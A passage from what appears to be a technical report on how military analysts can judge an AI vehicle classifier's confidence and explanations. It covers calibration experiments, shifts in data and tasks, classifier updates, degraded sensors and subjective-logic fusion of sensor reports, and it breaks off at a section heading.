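An analyst might learn to discount the confidence figures from a partner's overconfident classifier. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this in an online experiment with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second and saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each correct judgement earned one cent.

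The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so the only useful information was the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time. Each participant had one of four confidence signals:

| Signal | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
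| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as they learned to use the standard signal. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten.

Reversed confidence was much harder for people to handle. In that group, 44% of people were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. These people mostly ended up ignoring the confidence figure. That was better than believing it, but the figure would have been very informative if they had treated high confidence as low and low confidence as high.

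Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how people convert the AI's displayed confidence $c$ into their own estimate $v$ that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust and $w$ is how strongly the person responds to changes in confidence. After each trial, the person compares $v$ with what happened (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts $b$ and $w$ in proportion to the error. In the reversed group, people have to make $w$ negative.

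At the start, participants had an average $b$ of 0.60, so they treated 50% confidence as a 65% chance of being right. By the end, $b$ had fallen to -1.9 in the overconfident group, so that group treated 50% confidence as roughly a 13% chance.

The model also gives an estimate of how quickly a person could adjust. In the overconfident group, a wrong answer moved $b$ by 0.46 times the error on average. A typical person who sees the AI give a wrong answer at 50% confidence would therefore lower $b$ from 0.60 to about 0.30, and would then treat 50% confidence as a 57% chance that the AI is right. A second such mistake would lower this to 51% and a third to 45%, so the person would have to see three such mistakes in a row before thinking that an answer at 50% confidence is more likely wrong than right.

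An analyst with only a few cases could not count on learning as much. Over the first ten trials, people with the overconfident AI did little better than chance, despite feedback after every trial. The experiment also made learning easier in other ways. An AI that is wrong half the time makes about 25 mistakes in 50 trials, while the vehicle classifier would make about five. The confidence signal was also so informative that someone who used it perfectly would have scored 97%. However, the analyst can look at the vehicle for evidence, whereas looking at the dots did not help participants.

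The participants had to learn one correction that applied to every trial, but even a corrected confidence of 95% can be far too high for the few camouflaged vehicles in that confidence group. The analyst needs to lower the figure only for those vehicles, which requires knowing part of the error boundary, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly people could learn this.

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can recalibrate a system's confidence themselves, designers may be able to deploy less well-calibrated systems without losing performance. This might be reasonable for an office tool that the same people use every day and whose mistakes they soon discover. It would be risky in a coalition, where an analyst may use a partner's classifier for a day and never learn which labels were wrong. The partner should therefore correct the confidence estimates beforehand wherever it has the data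 to do so.

### Numbers, frequencies and graphics

An estimate can appear as a number ("95%"), a frequency ("19 of 20 labels like this are right"), a graphic or a word such as "probably". Readers interpret such words differently, which is a particular problem between coalition partners. Marusich and colleagues report in their review of the evidence that numbers are more precise than words but become hard to take in when there are many at once. An analyst can easily read "95%" for one vehicle. With forty vehicles on a map, graphics such as fading icons may be more practical because the analyst can see at a glance where the doubtful labels are.

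Few studies directly compare numerical and graphical uncertainty estimates, but those that do suggest that the two formats lead to somewhat different decisions even when they show the same data. Both experts and novices misread graphics of uncertainty. Marusich and colleagues doubt that any single format is best, because the right one may vary with the task, the moment and the person.

A display can also show frequencies as dots. In a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people made decisions using displays of uncertain bus arrival times. In one type, the quantile dotplot, each dot stands for an equally likely arrival time, so a person can count the dots that fall before they would reach the stop. A 95% "tank" label would become 19 dots under "tank" and one under "truck". The dots make the possibility of error visible, but they take up more space than a number, and forty vehicles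 would need 800 dots.

People got better at the bus task as they received feedback on their decisions. The US Army's laboratory also took part in experiments on whether such practice carries over to new displays. In one, participants combined several uncertain estimates of a location to find the most likely place. With feedback, they improved on the displays they had practised with and on new ones. A follow-up used a related task that looked very different. People who had practised on the first task were much faster at the second than people who had not, but no more accurate.

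This is encouraging for an analyst who has to switch between partners' systems, because training on one display may make the next one easier. As Marusich and colleagues point out, it is unclear whether people became better at reading the display or at reasoning about the task. They recommend that researchers give people practice and feedback before concluding that people can't use uncertainty estimates. This seems right, and it means that results from first-time users may understate what a trained analyst could do. But these exercises teach people to use accurate estimates, so an analyst trained on them would still have to find out whether a particular partner's estimates can be believed.

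Feedback on how much people trust a system, rather than on whether its answers are right, has had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues cite 2020 work by Okamura and Yamada in which cues helped people adjust when they relied on a system too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that feedback on trust calibration did not make people's use of an automated aid more accurate. Such feedback also requires the system to detect when its outputs are wrong. This is easy in an experiment, but an operational system that could do it could correct its labels instead.

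### Adjusting the figure to the reader

Another approach is to change the displayed figure to allow for how people read probabilities. Nizri and colleagues based their adjustment on prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. According to this theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability is

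$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the amount of distortion. With $\gamma = 0.71$, an earlier estimate for people in the US, a displayed 90% feels like 79% and a displayed 10% feels like 17%. The adjustment runs the formula backwards. If the true probability is 80%, the system displays about 90%, so that it feels like 80%.

The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Different groups saw the network's original percentages, calibrated percentages, or adjusted versions of either. A control group saw forecasts unrelated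 to the outcomes.

Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's ratings followed the predictions. In both tasks, the ratings followed the predictions significantly more closely with both calibration and the adjustment than with calibration alone. The control group gave lower trust ratings than the other groups, which did not differ significantly from one another.

The adjustment makes the displayed figure miscalibrated, so only 80% of the labels displayed at 90% would be right. An analyst who copied "90%" into a report would mislead its readers, and software that combined the figure with another sensor's estimate would give it too much weight. The adjustment may also stop working, because *Learning to Trust* suggests that people given enough feedback would come to treat the displayed 90% as 80%.

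The measure of success is also a problem because it captures how closely people follow a prediction, not how well they decide. Someone who cancels whenever the chance of rain is above 30% may be sensible, but their ratings would jump at 30% instead of rising steadily with the forecast. An analyst who followed the classifier's confidence perfectly would score very well on this measure and still get C wrong if the classifier was confident about it.

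Some evidence suggests that exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve decisions as well as agreement. In a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, cited by Nizri and colleagues, people who received AI advice were more accurate when the AI appeared more confident than it was. This would make sense where people are too reluctant to take good advice. But exaggeration seems risky where an enemy is trying to make the AI confidently wrong, because it would also inflate the confidence shown for those mistakes. The coalition would probably do better to display the calibrated figure and train people to read it.

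### Answers from language models

The classifier's label looks the same whether its confidence is high or low. A language model's answer also suggests confidence through its wording and length, even without a numerical estimate. Steyvers, Tejeda and other colleagues studied this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). Participants read models' answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short factual questions, then estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities, hidden from participants, that the models had assigned to their answers.

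People in the study overestimated how accurate the models' answers were, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to "tank". It could give the analyst only that word, or add a paragraph about the low hull, the long barrel and the tracks in the mud. Based on these results, the analyst would probably trust the longer answer more, even though the probability is the same. The models in the study date from before 2025, and newer ones are more accurate, which could shrink the first gap. The effect of length depends more on readers, so there is less reason to expect it to disappear on its own.

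Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's probability, for example by expressing doubt when the probability was low. This fix takes little effort and doesn't distort the probability, but it can only be as good as that probability.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to professional analysts. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) concluded from earlier research that little was certain about how analysts use uncertainty information from foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. They planned to show analysts several outputs with uncertainty information and interview them about how they interpreted it. Interviews could reveal misunderstandings that online experiments miss, but a test with known answers would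 be needed to show whether uncertainty estimates help analysts catch wrong answers.

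## When data, tasks and models change

An analyst who has learned where the classifier makes mistakes still has to notice when that knowledge goes out of date. The enemy may repaint its vehicles or put out more decoys, headquarters may ask a different question, and developers may replace the classifier overnight. Premise 5 requires both explanations and uncertainty estimates to stay informative despite these changes.

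| Change | The classifier's errors | Explanations | Uncertainty estimates | The analyst's mental model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New camouflage | Unpredictable on the new paint | May mean nothing | Should rise, but often rise too little | Has a gap that the analyst may not notice |
| Decoys become common | Same kinds, different numbers | As good as before | Wrong, but correctable | Right about which images are hard, wrong about how often labels are right |
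| Judging threat, not type | A right label can lead to a wrong conclusion | Answer the old question | Answer the old question | Describes the wrong task |
| Updated classifier | Move to different images | Describe the new version | Need testing again | Out of date and possibly harmful |

### New inputs

Ideally, a classifier's confidence would fall as fast as its accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity, and compared ordinary networks with several methods of estimating uncertainty. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. Ensembles performed best at the higher levels, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Enlarging a single network did not have the same effect. When digit classifiers were given images that were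 not digits, most methods still produced confident labels.

Temperature scaling, a popular correction, did well on familiar images and poorly on distorted ones. It divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar images. In the earlier example, raw scores of 9 and 6 gave 95% confidence for "tank". A temperature of 1.5 turns them into 6 and 4, which lowers the confidence to 88%. But if the new paint on D produces scores of 9 and 3, the same temperature lowers the confidence only from 99.8% to 98%. Nobody has the labelled images of the new paint that developers would need to choose a better temperature.

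Those results come from older networks, and newer ones behave differently. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones on 97 altered versions of a large photo collection. The recent ones were underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, with an average calibration gap of 9.4 percentage points. As the images got harder, accuracy fell relative to confidence in all six networks, which made the older ones more overconfident but brought the recent ones closer to calibration. On a newly collected set of similar photos, the recent networks' calibration error fell by 2 to 4 points, while the older networks' rose by 2 to 5.

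Some of this robustness comes from two errors cancelling out. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of familiar vehicles but gives them an average confidence of only 80%. In a new region, its accuracy and average confidence both drop to 78%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If a partner had corrected the underconfidence beforehand by adding ten points, the analyst would now see 88%. Hekler and colleagues found this effect in practice. At the most severe level of distortion, correcting one recent network with temperature scaling raised its calibration error by 3.4 points. Partners should probably still correct a classifier's confidence before handing it over, but the correction helps less as conditions move away from the test images and can eventually do harm.

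It is also unclear which of these results applies to military images. When Hekler and colleagues repeated the comparison on four sets of medical images, a network's generation no longer mattered much. Both older and newer convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, a different type of network.

Results are much less encouraging for satellite and aerial images, which are closer to the analyst's work. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models under five levels of artificial cloud. Average accuracy was 84% on clear images, 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole image. Almost every model became overconfident. At the fifth level, calibration error ranged from 32 to 82 percentage points across models. Withholding low-confidence labels did not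 help, because the models remained confident about nearly all their labels.

Eight of the models were trained on satellite or aerial images, and most of the others on everyday photographs. The two groups were about equally well calibrated on clear images, but the satellite models became more overconfident under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that the satellite models' internal descriptions of an image changed less when clouds appeared, perhaps because training had rewarded them for ignoring such disturbances. The final layer would then have received similar numbers and produced similar confidence, even though the image no longer contained the information needed to label it correctly. If this is right, warnings based on distance from the training data would also be less reliable under cloud, because they use the same internal descriptions.

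A partner who chose a classifier for its calibration on clear images would learn almost nothing about its calibration under cloud. The correlation between the models' calibration rankings on clear images and at the third level of cloud was only 0.07, on a scale from -1 to 1. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

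Ensembles did not fix the problem in this study, but that doesn't contradict the 2019 result. Each ensemble consisted of five final layers on top of one unchanged network, so all five used the same description of the image. The predictions of five separately trained networks could have differed more. The clouds were also artificial, and a person might not have been able to label the worst images either. Still, a useful uncertainty estimate should be high when an image is unreadable.

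Results are better when developers adapt a whole network to the task. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them under realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a new location. Classifiers built by fine-tuning large pretrained models were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, both before and after the change. Ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results overall.

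For single classifiers, the most effective correction was to add unrelated close-ups of textures to the images the researchers used to adjust the confidence estimates. About one texture for every ten familiar images was enough, even when the task was reading mammograms. Presumably the correction then has to keep confidence low on pictures that belong to no class. However, adding textures often made calibration worse on familiar images. Ensembles did better when the researchers corrected each network in the ordinary way before averaging.

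An ensemble of fine-tuned networks therefore looks like the best choice for the vehicle classifier. But none of these studies included a deliberately disguised object. New paint changes far less of the image than total cloud cover does, and the enemy may have chosen the paint because it fools classifiers.

### Explanations of unfamiliar inputs

Grad-CAM, the heat-map method described earlier, always produces a map, even when the network has learned nothing relevant to the image. None of the grids it adds up represents D's new paint, but parts of the paint may happen to activate the grid for stripes. Suppose the highest total is 3.0 on C and 0.3 on D. Software usually rescales each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, which would make the two vehicles look equally well explained.

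A label can be correct even when its explanation looks odd. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (2023) gives an example from wildlife photographs, in which a classifier labels unfamiliar images correctly but the explanations also highlight tree branches. An analyst who saw something similar might reject a correct label. The analyst couldn't tell from the explanation alone whether the classifier had relied on the branches, which would make the explanation a useful warning, or whether the explanation was wrong about what the classifier used.

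Some saliency maps also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input data in a way that had no effect on the model, and many methods then attributed the output to the wrong parts of the input. For example, suppose a network multiplies a pixel's brightness, 2, by a weight of 3. Some methods measure the pixel's importance as brightness times weight, which gives 6. A new camera then adds 10 to every pixel, and developers adjust the network to subtract it. The label stays the same, but the measured importance is now 12 × 3 = 36. A method that uses only the weight gives 3 both times.

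Explanations may be more useful for detecting change across many images than for interpreting one strange image. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compares explanations of a model's outputs on old and new data. If the two sets differ systematically, the model is probably using its inputs differently. In the paper's tests, such differences could be a better sign of unusual behaviour than changes in the inputs or predictions, and detecting them doesn't require the correct answers. For example, paint might on average account for a fifth of the evidence for a label last month and half of it this week. A technician could then investigate, although the comparison needs a batch of vehicles and would come too late for the first D.

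Unfamiliar inputs can arise by accident, but an adversary can also search for inputs that make the classifier give a wrong label with high confidence or with a sensible-looking explanation, such as a tidy heat map. In contested conditions, high confidence or such an explanation is therefore weaker evidence that a label is correct than it was in testing, which makes it more important for the analyst to have a source that doesn't depend on the classifier.

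### When decoys become common

The classifier can also become less reliable even when every image looks familiar. Suppose developers train a version that separates real tanks from decoys, and it labels 90% of the tanks and 80% of the decoys correctly. The test data contains 900 tanks and 100 decoys, so the classifier labels 810 tanks and 20 decoys as tanks. Its "tank" label is therefore right 97.6% of the time.

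The enemy then puts out many more decoys of the same kind, and the next 1,000 objects are half tanks and half decoys. The classifier now labels 450 tanks and 100 decoys as "tank", so that label is right only 82% of the time. The network has not changed, and its explanations are as good as they were. A measure of unfamiliarity would stay low because decoys of this kind are not new to the network. But if the displayed confidence still reflects the old mixture, it is about 16 points too high.

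This error is unusually easy to correct:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new ratio of tanks to decoys}}{\text{old ratio of tanks to decoys}}$$

The old odds that a "tank" label was right were 810 to 20, or 40.5 to 1. The ratio of tanks to decoys has fallen from 9:1 to 1:1, so the new odds are 40.5 ÷ 9 = 4.5 to 1, which means the label has an 82% chance of being right. The coalition can estimate the new ratio without inspecting any vehicles, because the share of objects labelled "tank" has dropped from 83% to 55%, and with these error rates only an even mixture would produce 55%. If the enemy introduces a better decoy, the error rates change too and the calculation no longer works.

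When the mix of vehicles changes, the analyst's knowledge of the error boundary remains more useful than a general impression of the classifier's accuracy. If the confusing camouflage spreads from 100 of the original 1,000 vehicles to 300, the classifier alone is right on only 78.5%, so the analyst, who is right on 80%, would do better to ignore it than to always follow it. But an analyst who overrides it only on camouflaged vehicles still gets 90.5% right.

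Few experiments isolate changes in how common each class is. Four of the eight tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues studied included such changes, but other things changed too.

### From naming vehicles to judging threat

Headquarters might stop asking what the vehicles are and start asking which ones are dangerous. Of 100 vehicles labelled "truck" with 97% confidence, 97 are trucks. If ten of those trucks carry rocket launchers and the three mislabelled tanks are also dangerous, only 87 of the 100 vehicles are harmless. The classifier's confidence is still perfectly calibrated for vehicle type, but it is ten percentage points too high for an analyst who reads "truck" as "harmless".

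The explanation has the same problem. A heat map that correctly highlights the wheels shows why the classifier chose "truck", but not what the truck is carrying. Neither aid gives a warning, because the classifier still works on the task it was built for. The analyst has to notice that the task has changed, and a good record on the old task may make that harder.

One response is to build systems that assess how well they can do a given task under given conditions and report this in terms that people understand. DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, which began in 2019, set out to develop such systems. Their assessments are meant to go further than the confidence figure on a label, which applies to a single output and does not show whether the system is suited to the task.

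Conlon, Ahmed and colleagues have studied such self-assessment in robots. Before a mission, the robot simulates the task many times using its model of the environment and compares the results with what the person wants. In an online experiment published in 2022, people guided a simulated robot across a grid and could switch between steering it and letting it drive itself. When they saw the robot's self-assessment beforehand, their use of the self-driving mode more closely matched the robot's ability, and they performed better.

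A forecast made before the mission can go out of date, so the researchers later added a check that runs during the mission. The robot compares its observations with its model's predictions and repeats the assessment if they differ by more than a set amount. The researchers tested this in simulation and on a real robot.

The analyst could use the method with a drone that has to photograph 20 vehicles before dark. If the drone succeeds in 85 of 100 simulated flights, the analyst might let it fly alone. If strong wind then slows it well below the predicted speed, this triggers new simulations. If the drone succeeds in only 30 of these, the analyst can shorten the list of vehicles while there is still time.

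Threat judgments are much harder to assess in this way. A drone can have a reasonable model of wind and distance, but the classifier has no model of what the enemy intends to do with a truck. Somebody would have to test the classifier on vehicles whose danger is already known. A self-assessment is also only as good as the model behind it. The check during the mission can reveal that the model is wrong, but only after the robot observes something unexpected.

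### An update to the classifier

An AI update is easier to manage than new camouflage because the coalition controls its timing. But *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make the AI more accurate while making the human-AI team less accurate.

Suppose developers retrain the vehicle classifier on many more images of the confusing camouflage. It is now right on 97 of the 100 camouflaged vehicles, up from 40, but its score on the 100 night images has fallen to 50. It is right on 784 of the other 800 images, so its overall accuracy rises from 89.5% to 93.1%. The analyst alone is still right on 80% of each group.

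| What the analyst does after the update | Labels right (of 1,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides on camouflage, as before | 914 | 91.4% |
| Accepts every label | 931 | 93.1% |
| Overrides on camouflage and at night | 944 | 94.4% |
| Overrides only at night | 961 | 96.1% |

Before the update, the team reached 93.5% when the analyst overrode the classifier on camouflage. The same habit now gives 91.4%, which is worse than the 93.1% from accepting every label. Since 93.1% is still below the old result, the team does better than before only if the analyst learns about the night images. If a briefing has time for one sentence, it should be about this new weakness, because learning about it adds 30 correct labels, compared with 17 for learning that the old weakness is gone.

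Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits users' experience with a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{inputs that both versions get right}}{\text{inputs that the old version gets right}}$$

The old classifier was right on 895 vehicles. If 95 of those were in the night images, the new version must get at least 45 of those 95 wrong, so the score is at most 850 ÷ 895, or 95%. The overall score doesn't show that these new errors are all at night, so developers should probably calculate it separately for each important group of images.

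On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda D$$

Here $L$ is the usual training loss, $D$ is the loss on examples that the old version got right, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to compatibility. With this penalty, developers could make updates more compatible while still improving accuracy, though the improvement might be smaller.

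Suppose the penalty produces a version that is right on 60 of the camouflaged vehicles, 95 of the night images and 765 of the rest. On its own it is right on 92.0% overall, less than the other update. But an analyst who still overrides on camouflage gets 94.0% right with this version and 91.4% with the other. The more accurate update is better only if someone can teach the analyst its new error boundary. For an analyst at a remote post during an operation, the compatible version seems safer.

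Heat maps and confidence scores could help the analyst discover the change, if the new version produces good ones. The heat maps might stop highlighting paint, and confidence might fall at night. But a warning level that worked for the old version may be wrong for the new one, so developers have to test the uncertainty estimates again. If the new version's confidence stays at 95% on night images, the score gives the analyst no warning of the 50 errors there.

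Updates could also become continuous. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) proposes planning systems for army headquarters that keep adapting to new data and staff feedback, and that retain expertise when personnel rotate. This could reduce errors caused by stale data, which are a problem in long operations. But without release dates, users wouldn't know when to expect new errors, and each rotation would bring in people who hadn't followed the earlier changes. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, so it doesn't show how people would cope. Releasing changes in batches, with a short note on what has improved and what has got worse, would give users a better chance of coping.

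### How quickly people adjust

Marusich and colleagues describe three patterns that help explain why people's trust tends to lag behind changes in a system's reliability. A person's trust at one moment strongly predicts their trust at the next. Failures change it more than successes do. People also adjust their trust by smaller amounts as they gain experience.

These patterns would make the update harder for the analyst, and the person who knew the old version best could be the slowest to adapt. The old errors on camouflage left a strong impression that would take many successes to undo. An analyst who overrides every label on camouflaged vehicles may not notice the successes unless somebody later confirms what the vehicles were. The errors at night should have more effect, but after months with the classifier the analyst may treat them as bad luck.

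This last point is uncertain because the evidence for shrinking adjustments comes from systems whose reliability stayed constant. It makes sense to settle on an opinion of such a system, but people might stay more alert if they knew a system's reliability could change. People's reported trust may also change at a different speed from their reliance.

Warning cues like those Okamura and Yamada tested can speed up the adjustment. After the update, such a cue might appear the third time the analyst overrides a label on a camouflaged vehicle, with the message "this version is right on 97% of these". To produce it, the software needs the new version's accuracy on camouflaged vehicles and a rough estimate of the analyst's. Developers can measure the classifier's accuracy before they release an update, but they cannot do so for D's paint, so these cues are better suited to planned changes than to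 surprises.

Software could also learn from experience when to trust the AI. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses among options, receives a reward and learns which option is best in which circumstances. For each vehicle, it would take in the conditions (such as night or camouflage), the classifier's label and the analyst's opinion. It would then estimate the best answer and mark both the label and the analyst's opinion as something to trust or not. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, which helps if a partner owns the classifier.

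Following this indicator would have earned 10 to 38% more reward than people's actual decisions did, based on data from three earlier studies of people working with AI. Henrique and Santos did not test whether people would follow it. The indicator also learns only from decisions with recorded outcomes. With quick feedback, it might detect the night problem within a few dozen night images. Without feedback, it would keep recommending overrides on camouflage, just like the analyst.

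## When sensors and networks are degraded

An AI service can also fail when dust covers the camera's lens, jamming drops or delays its photographs, or an enemy replaces them with fakes before they reach the analyst. Premise 5 then requires the explanation or the uncertainty estimate to reveal the damage, but some kinds of damage leave no trace in the image.

| Damage | Example | What the classifier can detect by itself | What must come from elsewhere |
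|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Dust on the lens | Often, that the image is unusual | Whether the lens or the scene is the cause |
| Missing | A dropped photograph | A gap, if photographs arrive on a schedule | Why the photograph is missing |
| Late | A photograph from ten minutes ago | Nothing | When the camera took it |
| Conflicting | The camera reports a tank, a microphone a truck | Nothing, if it receives only camera images | The microphone's report, and which sensor is faulty |
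| Falsified | Old footage inserted into the link | Very little, if the fake is good | Whether the sender and the message are genuine |

Uncertainty estimates are best suited to noisy data, but even then they can fail, as the satellite models that stayed confident under thick cloud show. Missing data should be easy to detect, but software sometimes fills a gap by repeating the last image, so the classifier receives an outdated image that looks normal.

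Late photographs are a clear problem for premise 5. Suppose the analyst receives a sharp picture of a tank beside a bridge. The label is right, the heat map highlights the tank and the uncertainty is rightly low, but the camera took the picture ten minutes ago. At 30 km/h, the tank could now be 5 km away. Only a time stamp would show the analyst how old the picture is, and the sender's and receiver's clocks have to agree.

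Falsified images are even harder to detect, because a good fake looks like an ordinary input. A digital signature can show that an image came from a particular camera and was not altered on the way, but not that the camera was pointed at a real tank.

A program that follows an object over time has more information for checking its own output. If a truck seems to jump 300 metres in a second, either the sensor or the tracker is wrong. *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) develops such a check for software that tracks one object among misleading sensor readings. But the check would presumably not detect that a sensor feed had been replaced with a recording of a truck driving normally.

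### The Army's categories

Knowing that uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic doesn't tell the analyst whether to have the lens cleaned or wait for the network to recover. The finer categories that Marusich and colleagues want are meant to help with that choice. They come from the US Army Research Laboratory's work on "uncertainty of information". *Data Sources and the Uncertainty of Information (UoI) Experimental Research* (Raglin, Emlet and colleagues, 2022) lists seven types of defect: inconsistent, corrupt, disjoint, incomplete, imprecise, complicated and questionable. A defect can come from a device, the information itself, the network or the way a display presents the data.

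For example, an analyst who saw "incomplete, network" would know to wait or use another link, while one who saw "corrupt, device" would know to have someone check the camera. A classifier can't produce most of these labels from an image alone, so they have to come from equipment that monitors the sensors and the network.

Raglin and colleagues also propose combining everything into one value for each decision. In simplified form, it is

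$$\text{UoI} = \sum T S + \sum W D$$

where $S$ stands for the sources, $T$ for the weights of the defect types, $D$ for the factors that matter to the decision and $W$ for their importance. This seems less useful than the labels. A total of 0.7 would no longer show the analyst which device or link to check. It also isn't a probability, so developers can't test it by counting how often labels with a value of 0.7 turn out to be wrong.

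The list of defects isn't settled either. Marusich and colleagues' 2025 version drops "complicated" and adds "imperfect" and "inaccurate". Neither version has a category for late information, a serious omission because lateness is hard to detect from the data. An accurate photograph that arrives ten minutes late would have to be labeled "questionable" or "inaccurate", and neither label would show the analyst that the problem is timing.

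Raglin and colleagues asked 26 soldiers to rank the four sources of uncertainty by how much each concerned them. For a convoy escort, 13 soldiers were most concerned about the information itself, nine about the network, three about the display and one about the devices. In a second scenario, about defending a valley, they were divided over the network, most often ranking it highest or second-lowest, in equal numbers. The study shows what soldiers expect to worry about, but it didn't test whether the labels help them make better decisions.

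### Combining reports from several sensors

Another sensor can help when the camera is unreliable, but somebody has to decide how much weight each report deserves. Subjective logic, the system behind the formulas of evidential deep learning, offers a way to do this. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes its basic unit, an opinion, as four numbers. For the claim "this vehicle is a tank", they are belief $b$, disbelief $d$, uncertainty $u$ and a base rate $a$, which is the probability of a tank before any evidence arrives. The first three add up to 1, and the probability of a tank is

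$$P = b + a u$$

Suppose the base rate is 0.5, so the probability is the belief plus half the uncertainty. The camera reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which gives 85%. An acoustic sensor, which picks up engine noise, reports (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which gives 35%.

These opinions also correspond to amounts of evidence. As *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) explains, $p$ observations for a claim and $n$ against it produce the opinion

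$$(b, d, u) = \frac{(p,\; n,\; 2)}{p + n + 2}$$

The camera's opinion is worth 16 observations for "tank" and 2 against. The acoustic sensor's is worth about 1.3 for and 3.3 against.

Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence from both sensors. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) gives the formulas, which for two opinions are

$$b = \frac{b_1 u_2 + b_2 u_1}{u_1 + u_2 - u_1 u_2}, \qquad u = \frac{u_1 u_2}{u_1 + u_2 - u_1 u_2}$$

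with disbelief calculated in the same way as belief. Here the bottom of each fraction is 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.03 = 0.37. Belief is (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ 0.37 = 0.70, and uncertainty is 0.03 ÷ 0.37 = 0.08. The probability of a tank is about 74%.

Now suppose a technician reports that the camera is damaged. The analyst's software can discount its opinion by a level of trust $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$b' = t b, \qquad d' = t d, \qquad u' = 1 - t b - t d$$

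With $t = 0.5$, the camera's opinion becomes (0.4, 0.05, 0.55). Combining it with the acoustic sensor's report now gives a 46% probability that the vehicle is a tank, just under even.

| Reports combined | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability of a tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and acoustic sensor | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 74% |
| Discounted camera and acoustic sensor | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 46% |
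| Camera counted twice, and acoustic sensor | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Discounted camera counted twice, and acoustic sensor | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 53% |

Discounting the camera's confident report by half cuts its evidence by 91%, from 18 observations to about 1.6. Even at a trust level of $t = 0.9$, the combined probability drops from 74% to 65%, and it falls below 50% when $t$ is under about 0.63. Because the result depends heavily on $t$, which someone may have to guess, it would be sensible to show the analyst the result for several levels of trust.

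The base rate matters more as uncertainty grows. If only one in ten vehicles in the area is a tank, the 74% falls to 71%, but the 46% falls to 36%.

Discounting a report from a distrusted source is meant to replace the report's claim with uncertainty. If a broken camera reports a tank, for example, that is no evidence of a truck. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) compares several discounting methods and argues that they should generally raise uncertainty. It criticises a simple rule that leaves a source's certain denial at full strength, however little anyone trusts the source. Under that rule, an enemy who controlled one sensor could make the analyst's software rule out a tank completely.

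Fusion can also hide a conflict between sensors. Suppose a second camera reports (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for the same vehicle, the reverse of the first camera's opinion. Fusing the two gives a probability of 50% with an uncertainty of only 0.05, much like the result for a familiar vehicle at an awkward angle. The analyst might ask for another photograph even though one camera is probably faulty. The software should therefore display strong disagreement between sensors separately from the fused result. Jøsang, Costa and Blasch argue more generally in *Determining Model Correctness for Situations of Belief Fusion* that no single way of combining beliefs suits every situation.

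### When one report counts twice

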